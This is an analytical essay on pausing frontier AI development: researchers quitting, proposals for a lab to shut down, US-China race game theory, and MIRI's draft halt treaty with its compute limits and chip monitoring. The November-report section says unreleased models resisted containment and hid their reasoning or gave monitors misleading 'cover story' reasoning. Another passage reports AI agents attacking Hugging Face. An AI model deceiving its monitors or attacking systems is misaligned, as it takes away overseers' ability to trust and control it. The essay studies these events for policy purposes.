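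One reply distinguished between causing harm and declining to protect a reckless company from the consequences of its choices. A researcher who leaves doesn't cause the next incident, just as someone who quits a careless chemical company doesn't cause its next leak. The moral distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the incident would lead to a halt. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Gwern's point that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Some people will see a minor bug that a company can easily patch where others see a warning shot.

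Events in the summer of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of the argument for quitting. OpenAI had an alignment team, but the company's agents still attacked Hugging Face. The attack helped lead to an employee statement, pauses in some of the companies' work, and public support for slowing down. Safety staff hadn't prevented this warning shot, and some of them helped use it to pressure their employers.

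Instead of quitting or working quietly, safety researchers could stay at a lab and speak out. *Safety researchers should take public stance*, another LessWrong post, called on them to say openly that development should stop. One person who replied was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, but didn't campaign for it in 2025 because the political will was missing. If many people privately reason this way, each of them adds to the lack of visible support that discourages the others.

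### The November report

More insiders spoke up in November, though anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some, they said, had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them.

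Many employees no longer believed their company could release such models safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Those with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when it was costly. Anthropic had delayed a training run.

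The report is good evidence that insiders learn important things first. It's weaker evidence that they can change what happens, because the sources went to a journalist while their companies were still arguing about what to do. It also raises a problem for the influence argument, because both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Customers and the press pressure companies partly by comparing their products, which they can't do with models they never see. If the most dangerous models stay inside, much more will depend on the employees and on any evaluators the company lets in.

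### Closing down as a signal

Michael Dickens wants a whole company to do what Coxon did. He proposes that any leading AI company should shut down and announce that nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe. He thinks governments would find it hard to ignore the closure of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and other companies might see that coordination was possible. In his view, this would change the situation companies often describe, in which they can't stop because someone else would continue. He concedes that a shutdown probably wouldn't lead to good regulation by itself, but thinks it is more likely to help than racing ahead with a little safety research on the side.

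One objection is that the public might misread the signal sent by closing a lab. A commenter thought that if almost any company other than OpenAI or Anthropic closed, people would see a loss-making business with a noble excuse. Anthropic would be harder to dismiss this way now that it has reported two consecutive profitable quarters.

One objection to closing an AI company is that it could no longer do safety research. Dickens doubts that the companies' research is reducing the risk of a takeover by much. His milder option, to stop building but keep funding safety work, would avoid the objection. He also believes Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, and he doesn't consider fear of investor lawsuits a serious reason to risk everyone's life. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so many more people would lose money if it closed.

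Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own now. Some developers have made clear that they would continue whatever others did, so a company can't assume that the rest would follow its example. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should stop developing frontier AI and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that the company would do so. Dickens reasonably asks anyone with this view how people will recognize that the time has come, and why they should expect the company to follow through.

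To extend the earlier illustration to this proposal, suppose that closing the lab would lose its 5% reduction in risk but prevent three months of acceleration, raising risk by 2% on net, and that an international halt would cut the risk in half. Closing would then break even if it made a halt four percentage points more likely. That is a small change, but nobody knows whether a shutdown would achieve it, and a company can't easily undo a shutdown if it fails. Irving's plan for a lab to stop training and resume if nobody follows would sacrifice less, though governments might also take it less seriously.

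### Who stands to gain

Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in the outcome. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Many of their employees own shares. An argument that lets them keep building while feeling that they are protecting the world deserves extra scrutiny. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of trying to raise the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies.

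The critics have interests too. A comment on *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that researchers who believe the risks are very high may, consciously or not, emphasize ambiguous evidence to encourage caution. A frightening incident can help organizations that campaign against AI raise the donations they need. Lambert thinks many lab employees are out of touch and puts the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He also supports open models and says he feels exposed to a backlash against them. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to prefer evidence that someone who doesn't share them can check.

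Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks the companies can't provide such checks themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals for pacing all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei's worries also didn't lead him to delay selling shares.

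Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He argues that bank supervisors do better because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose large fines.

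After Karpf wrote his criticism, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports, and Amodei called for a federal law that would require embedded evaluators everywhere. Both steps address part of that criticism. A law would address more of it if the government also chose and paid the evaluators, because a company that disliked their findings couldn't end their access. The evaluators might still want better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect.

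## Would rivals stop too?

A federal law could put evaluators in every American AI company, but it would not bind Chinese companies. The argument that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway therefore applies to countries as well as companies. If every American company stopped, Chinese companies could take the lead, and the only effect might be that superintelligence is built a little later and in a different country.

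In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the argument to companies. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Axios described it as the first frontier lab to do so explicitly. A short pause sets a single company back less than the comparison suggests. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training, but OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

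A government can also resolve the dilemma for companies in its own country by ordering them all to stop on the same day, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

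Wu's plans are a good reason to expect that China would continue if America stopped alone. They are weaker evidence of how China would respond to an offer from America to stop together, which depends on what each government thinks it would gain or lose.

### A game with invented numbers

Suppose two equally matched states each choose whether to halt or to race. A joint halt is worth 3 to each. A state that races alone and succeeds gets 5, and the state that trails gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of leading, which is worth 2.5. A catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 20, even if that state halted, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not stay within one country.

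Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if one state races. If the other state halts, racing is worth

5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5 − 25*p*

This is more than 3 when *p* is below 8%. If the other state races, halting is worth −20*p*, while racing too is worth 2.5 − 22.5*q*, where *q* is the chance of catastrophe when both race. This chance is somewhat higher than *p* because both states are hurrying.

| Risk with one racer / two racers | Both halt | Race while the other halts | Halt while the other races | Both race |
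|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 8% | 3 | 3.75 | −1 | 0.7 |
| 10% / 15% | 3 | 2.5 | −2 | −0.9 |
| 20% / 25% | 3 | 0 | −4 | −3.1 |

At a risk of 5%, each state gains by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.7 each, when they could have had 3 each by halting, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 10% or 20%, a state does best to halt if the other halts, so neither has a reason to cheat on a joint halt. The problem is then whether each trusts the other to halt.

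Even at 20%, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. A state that halts alone gives up its chance of leading and remains exposed to the rival's mistakes. It avoids only the extra risk that a second racer adds. In this game, that extra risk would have to be at least about nine percentage points for halting alone to make sense.

States also need less trust in each other to halt a more dangerous technology. At a 10% risk, a state should halt only if it is at least 69% confident that the other will. At a 20% risk, it needs to be only about 23% confident. Convincing a government that AI is dangerous can therefore partly substitute for convincing it that its rival is honest.

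But the two governments may disagree about the danger. If one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the less worried government will race whatever the other does, and the more worried one will then do better by racing too. A halt can hold without enforcement only if both are worried enough.

The value of the joint halt is the easiest number to dispute. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a decade might give it a 1. If one state halted, the other would then do better by racing at any risk below 16%, and both states would prefer a race to a joint halt if the risk with two racers were below about 7%.

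### Two published models

The best-known early model of this kind is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build AI first, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. As Roussel and colleagues summarize it, competition leads teams to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. But in the model, a disaster is never worse than losing to one's bitterest enemy, so it doesn't cover a state that would rather come second than risk extinction.

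Roussel and colleagues allow for such a state. Their two states either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make the technology as safe as possible. They base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs *C*, which can be any size. A state should answer a pause with a pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *L* − 1

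Here *r* is the risk from racing and *L* is the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. The last term, *σ*, measures how uncertain it is what building superintelligence takes. A state should pause even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1) × *L* − 1

The next table applies these formulas to bitter rivals (*W* = 1) who know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence (*σ* = 0.1). One column is for evenly matched states, and the other is for a leader with an 88% chance of winning.

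| Cost of catastrophe, where a safe win is worth 1 | Evenly matched | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 4 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause, even without trust | Both pause |

At a risk of 15%, the invented game above, in which a catastrophe was four times as bad as a win was good, also gives a trust problem between equals, so it agrees with the published model. The published model adds the effect of a lead. A clear leader can pause and will probably still win. The follower is harder to persuade, because a rival's pause is its best opportunity to catch up. Greater uncertainty helps both sides hold back. With *σ* at 0.1, evenly matched states should pause without needing to trust each other once a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad as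 a win is good. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, that figure falls to about 2.2.

The model may overstate the value of a pause because it assumes that a pause removes the risk completely, so that one of the two states then builds superintelligence safely and gets the full reward. If years of work reduced the risk only from 15% to 10%, a pause would be worth much less. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. Their states choose once, agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and have no domestic politics, whereas a real president has to think about the next election.

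They conclude that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume, since governments increasingly see AI as dangerous. This argument is less convincing than their mathematics. Their evidence includes open letters, polls of Americans, Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked when he returned to office. Little of it concerns China. Two of the paper's seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

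### How worried are the two governments?

Trump's public statements suggest that the United States would race whatever its rival did. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September, then told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. On 24 September, hours before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

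China's account of the meeting doesn't quite support him. In the Foreign Ministry's summary, which Stan quotes, Xi said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that "AI must be kept under human control." The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he said much the same in public that day. He had called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and he repeated the point about human control when he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Foreign Ministry's account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

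So China's top officials say that people must stay in control of AI. In these statements Xi did not put a number on the danger, mention extinction or propose that anyone slow down. "Human control" could mean keeping an AI from escaping its developers, but it could equally mean keeping weapons under human command or chatbots under state supervision. A country that is behind also has a selfish reason to favor common rules, since they may restrain the leader more. The statements would be better evidence of real worry if China had given something up for safety. When the American executives called for a slowdown in September, Berkowitz wrote that nothing similar was happening in China.

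Beijing's first response was to dismiss those calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reported on 14 September. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He had something to object to in Amodei's essay, which said a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. It is hard to tell whether China was rejecting a slower pace or a plan for America to slow down while staying ahead. Xi's remarks ten days later fit the second reading somewhat better.

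If that reading is right, the usual argument for racing is partly out of date, because it assumes that China is the country that would refuse to stop. In the autumn of 2026, it was the American president who publicly refused. Nobody has tested whether Xi would accept real limits, because the United States has not offered any.

### The incident hotline

The two governments have agreed on something much smaller. During Xi's state visit in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as China's state news agency Xinhua announced on the 26th in *Urgent* (2026). According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue".

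On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

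After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, and that American labs needed to keep their lead. Both countries give up little by agreeing to this, because neither has to build less capable AI to comply.

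Even so, the hotline could matter in a game that depends on beliefs. A Chinese official who learned the details of something like the Hugging Face attack directly from Washington might take the danger more seriously than one who had read about it in an American executive's essay. Each report that turned out to be true would also make the next one easier to trust. But to use the hotline, a government has to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival and possibly reveal what its models can do. It can say nothing instead, so the hotline will be least useful for the incidents a government most wants to hide.

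### How long is the American lead?

If Amodei is right that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of China, the length of that lead determines how much time America could take for safety without an agreement.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That estimate is now almost a year old and covers only released models. Axios reported in the summer that openly available Chinese models were closing the gap. The American lead in chips is longer. Bessent said in November that China's own chips were probably "many years behind".

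A seven-month lead is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants for alignment research, and far shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks the world needs.

The United States could try to lengthen its lead. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. With less compute, Chinese developers would take longer to catch up during an American slowdown. But Beijing already objects to the export controls, and tightening them three days before a summit probably didn't make it more receptive to a request for joint restraint. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits on both sides.

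### Who goes first

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The dare has some merit, because an executive risks very little by saying that everyone should slow down. But a company that refuses to go first may still be sincere. A fisherman can honestly want a limit on everyone's catch and still keep fishing until there is one, since holding back alone would leave more fish for the other boats. Sacks also thinks a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so by his own reasoning the companies would have to harm their country to prove their honesty.

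Anthropic has since gone first in a small way, with its 14-day waiting period and six-week training delay. Neither comes close to using up the American lead, and it is hard to claim that either has helped China much. They probably do little to convince a skeptic such as Sacks.

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks fail. If it did have to resume, Lifland would also want it to look for ways to slow China down.

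This plan is a better answer to the race argument than a promise to stop forever, because the pause ends if China exploits it. If the lead is seven months and the talks take three, America would still be about four months ahead when it resumed, even if China had continued at full speed. Chinese leaders would also learn more from an actual pause than from a speech, since a government only pretending to worry would be unlikely to give up three months.

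Supporters of a surgical pause would save America's lead until just before dangerous AI arrives, then use it for alignment research. The AI Futures Project's plan would use part of that lead now, for a chance at an agreement that would gain many years. If an agreement is fairly likely, the plan is clearly the better use of a few months. If Chinese leaders have already decided to race, America gets some extra time to study current models but has less left for the most dangerous stage.

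China could also agree to talk and then stall while its companies caught up. To prevent this, America could set a deadline for the talks or ask China to pause during them too. A deadline would be simpler, because a Chinese promise to pause would be of little use unless American inspectors could verify it.

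## Could a halt be verified, and would it last?

If the United States and China agreed to a halt, their inspectors could follow the fairly detailed plan in the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. They would count AI chips, check what people were using them for, and look for research on forbidden topics. MIRI accepts that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and suggests smaller first steps, including a hotline like the one the two countries have since set up. MIRI thought the draft would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it, and AI has progressed a great deal since then.

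### How much training the treaty would allow

The treaty limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers can estimate the FLOP before training, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities that early.

| Training run | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
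| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Medium-sized run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Small run | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |

By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. People could keep using these models, and governments can't withdraw the many that have public weights, but the 10²³ FLOP limit would stop anyone from improving them much. For a medium-sized run, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only training methods from an approved list. Larger runs could still go ahead for purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine if the treaty's technical body judged them safe.

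### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. The treaty measures computing power in multiples of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to register them and keep them where inspectors could visit. Owners could still use the chips for permitted work, such as running existing chatbots.

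The number 16 comes from how long an illegal run would take on unregistered hardware. At a realistic but optimistic speed, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 10¹⁵)

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When inspectors should have found the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
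| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

Governments would legally have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but MIRI expects that finding the smallest ones would take two years. The largest are easy to find, because a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Its power lines are visible in satellite images, and inspectors could visit aluminum smelters, which also use a lot of power, to make sure nobody had converted one into a data center. Intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips too. MIRI is unsure whether they could find clusters of 1,000, and thinks those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

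The search matters because a relatively small number of hidden chips could be enough to break the ban. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the Chinese government secretly gathered 100,000 of them in one place, it could reach the banned level of training in an afternoon. Inspectors would therefore also need sales records, interviews with technicians and protection for whistleblowers.

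New chips are easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest details. But there would be many chips to track. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI chips that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

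Inspectors would also have to tell whether a registered chip was training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips, so slow cables would restrict a data center mostly to running models. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work an owner had declared and check whether the results matched. Chips that reliably report their own use would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch the chips off. Scher (2025), who helped write the treaty, acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

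### Research, inspectors and force

The treaty also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or violations harder to detect, including work on better training methods, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Some restricted research could go on under supervision, but it would be illegal to carry out, fund, teach or publish the rest. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where people with relevant experience worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

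A technical body would run the system under a council that at first had two members, the United States and China. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten the limits immediately, but the tighter limits would lapse after 30 days unless the council agreed to keep them. A country that suspected a secret site in another could ask for a *challenge inspection*, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the council's approval.

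This procedure leaves the treaty weakest in dealing with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block inspections of its own sites, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting each run its own intelligence effort. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious.

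If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member could take "protective actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing a data center. The other members would agree not to retaliate. Members could also take these actions against countries outside the treaty. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

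MIRI gives precedents for such force, including the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 strikes on Iraq. In each case, a much stronger country or alliance acted against a weaker one. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war. The main deterrent would be that if one cheated, the other would start racing again.

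Possible conditions for lifting the halt include a field of alignment research with a record of success over several years, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project to build it. MIRI leaves the details open. Since both council members must agree to relax the limits, either could keep the halt in place indefinitely, which worries critics. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoria on technology into those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, and those that became permanent bans.

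### The models that already exist

The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. That assumption is now out of date, since models like Claude already write much of the code for AI research and can choose some of the experiments. A government could keep such a model running on registered chips, as the treaty permits, and use it for research the treaty forbids.

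MIRI anticipated this problem and wrote that once AI could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Controlling use would be more intrusive, and perhaps impossible to do well, because inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do. Governments could avoid some of the problem by locking away the strongest models, but people could then no longer use them.

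### Falling costs

A fixed limit on training also gets weaker as methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. Suppose training some dangerous model today would take 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit. If the trend continued, in a little over four years developers could train an equally capable model without exceeding the limit.

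Other figures suggest that the limit might fail sooner. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. If training costs also fell 13-fold a year, the dangerous model would fit within the limit in under two years.

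But this estimate, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) explains, covers the price of running finished models, while the treaty limits the operations used to train them. Running a model can become cheaper because chips improve or companies cut their prices. A developer may even spend more on training to produce a small model that is cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall in running costs, of five- to tenfold a year.

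Estimates of training compute would be more relevant, but people dispute those too. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an ability someone else has already reached may fall 60-fold a year. One commenter considered this an overestimate, and the figure is probably also a poor guide to a secret project trying to build something new, which would have no stronger model to copy.

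Lower running costs matter if a banned model leaks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Someone who stole a small but dangerous model might need only one such card to run it, far below the 16-chip limit.

The technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, but not for long. If methods improved threefold each year, it would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts they could and thinks it would be wrong to try. So a long halt depends on the restrictions on research. These would probably slow progress a good deal, because past gains came from thousands of people sharing their results and running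 ever larger experiments. But one discovery could still undo years of restraint. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

### Splitting a training run into small pieces

An evader could also split a training run across many sites, each below the 16-chip limit, and connect them over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that methods needing less communication between sites could make training harder to detect and shut down. The treaty's first version already banned such a network, but inspectors who found one site might not have been able to prove that it was part of one.

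MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a fix that would also count any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory combined, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The evader would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one without anyone revealing the operation.

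Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is also fairly reassuring. It points out that few companies own enough chips for such a project and that cloud providers can see who rents theirs. But the simulations extrapolate from smaller experiments, and a better method for training across slow connections could change the result. This is one reason the treaty restricts research on such methods.

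### How intrusive is too intrusive?

Many people who would accept inspectors in data centers would object to officials questioning scientists about their ideas. MIRI agrees that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the powers its treaty would give them. But it thinks the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because that course could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

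Governments already use similar powers over other dangerous technologies. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Countries have declared 97 factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention and verifiably destroyed most of them. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen works it out. After the Cold War, an international center paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work.

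The comparison works well for chips because, like nuclear material, they are physical objects that come from a few places, but it works less well for ideas. MIRI counts about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, a small enough group to interview, but perhaps tens of millions of people know the basics. A few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach that intelligence agencies would miss. Nuclear secrecy also has an uncertain legal basis. The US government dropped a 1979 case against a publication that planned to print the secret of the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates free speech.

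AI controls would also have to work better than nuclear ones, because if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the world wouldn't survive even one failure. It has survived several failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea left and then tested one.

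### Overhang

A halt could make the next stage of development more sudden. Suppose it stopped large training runs for five years but chip factories carried on as before. Epoch AI found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, there would be about 119 times as much when the halt ended. This unused potential is called an *overhang*. A company that had trained its last model on 100,000 chips might train its next on the equivalent of 12 million, skipping the models in between that could have shown developers what was going wrong. If training methods also kept improving threefold a year, the combined jump would be nearly 29,000-fold.

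A treaty can prevent much of this overhang. MIRI's draft restricts research on training methods and more efficient chips, and it lets the council cap chip production at roughly the level needed to replace old chips and expand supply a little. But the council doesn't have to set a cap, and it might not want to, because more chips would let more people use existing AI. Governments could also raise the training limit gradually at the end of the halt, so that nobody could use all the spare hardware at once. This would work only if they still controlled the chips, so overhang is most dangerous when a halt collapses.

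### A new deal or a better one

Soon after Sanders introduced his data center bill in March 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that stopping would throw away unusually good conditions. There is little overhang now, several private companies lead the field instead of a government or a monopoly, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht warned that the companies leading after a pause might be less open to public pressure and might operate outside democracies.

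A critic on LessWrong objected that comparing a pause to a fresh draw ignores its purpose, which is to improve the situation. The critic also thought that competition between companies was driving the race, and that it hardly mattered who led if nobody could control the result.

Leicht conceded in reply that the point about buying time was fair and that he hadn't developed his own point well. But he doubted that today's companies and their financing would survive a pause. He argued that people would still know advanced AI was possible, and that some would look for ways to build it that needed fewer chips and attracted less attention. Governments might then start their own projects.

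Leicht's argument is more persuasive against a halt in one country, which he thinks is the most likely kind. American politicians could pass a domestic ban before an election and leave the treaty for later, while investment and talent moved abroad. His critic expected the president or the national security agencies to prevent this. If a halt under a treaty like MIRI's ended as planned, a jointly monitored project would follow, so there need not be a new race. Leicht's worry would still apply if the treaty broke down first.

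### If the halt breaks down

A halt could break down very quickly. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit, in about 12 days. The treaty gives a country five days just to explain a suspected violation. Even a rumor might start a breakdown, because leaders who believed a rival had a secret project might abandon the treaty and race openly. By then, an overhang could make the race faster than the one the treaty had stopped.

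Some readers of the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposed, as a safeguard, that governments destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and specialized machines needed to make more. MIRI estimates that without chips or a supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. But the world would lose much of its present use of AI, and stock markets would probably crash. MIRI isn't convinced that the extra time would justify these losses.

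One of Plan A's authors thought that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it could make a secret project more dangerous. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have little advantage in a world full of legal data centers, but might have a decisive one if everyone else had destroyed their chips. Finding every chip therefore becomes more important as the total number falls.

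Governments could also keep the chips and make them harder to misuse. MIRI suggests switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Each government would then have to trust its rival not to shut down its data centers during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

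## What does waiting cost, and what does it buy?

Even if the United States and China could verify a halt and trusted each other to keep it, they would still have to decide how long it should last. Researchers could use each extra year to make AI safer, but people would also die that year of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. A simple model shows how the best length depends on a few disputed quantities. The values used here are invented for illustration.

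Let *t* be the number of years people wait before building superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe when they build it is

*r*(*t*) = *a* + *d* × e^(−*kt*)

Here *a* is the risk that never goes away, *d* is the risk that research can remove, and *k* is how fast waiting removes it. Each year of waiting brings a loss of *c*, measured in the same units as risk. If *c* is 0.01, a year's delay is as bad as one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk.

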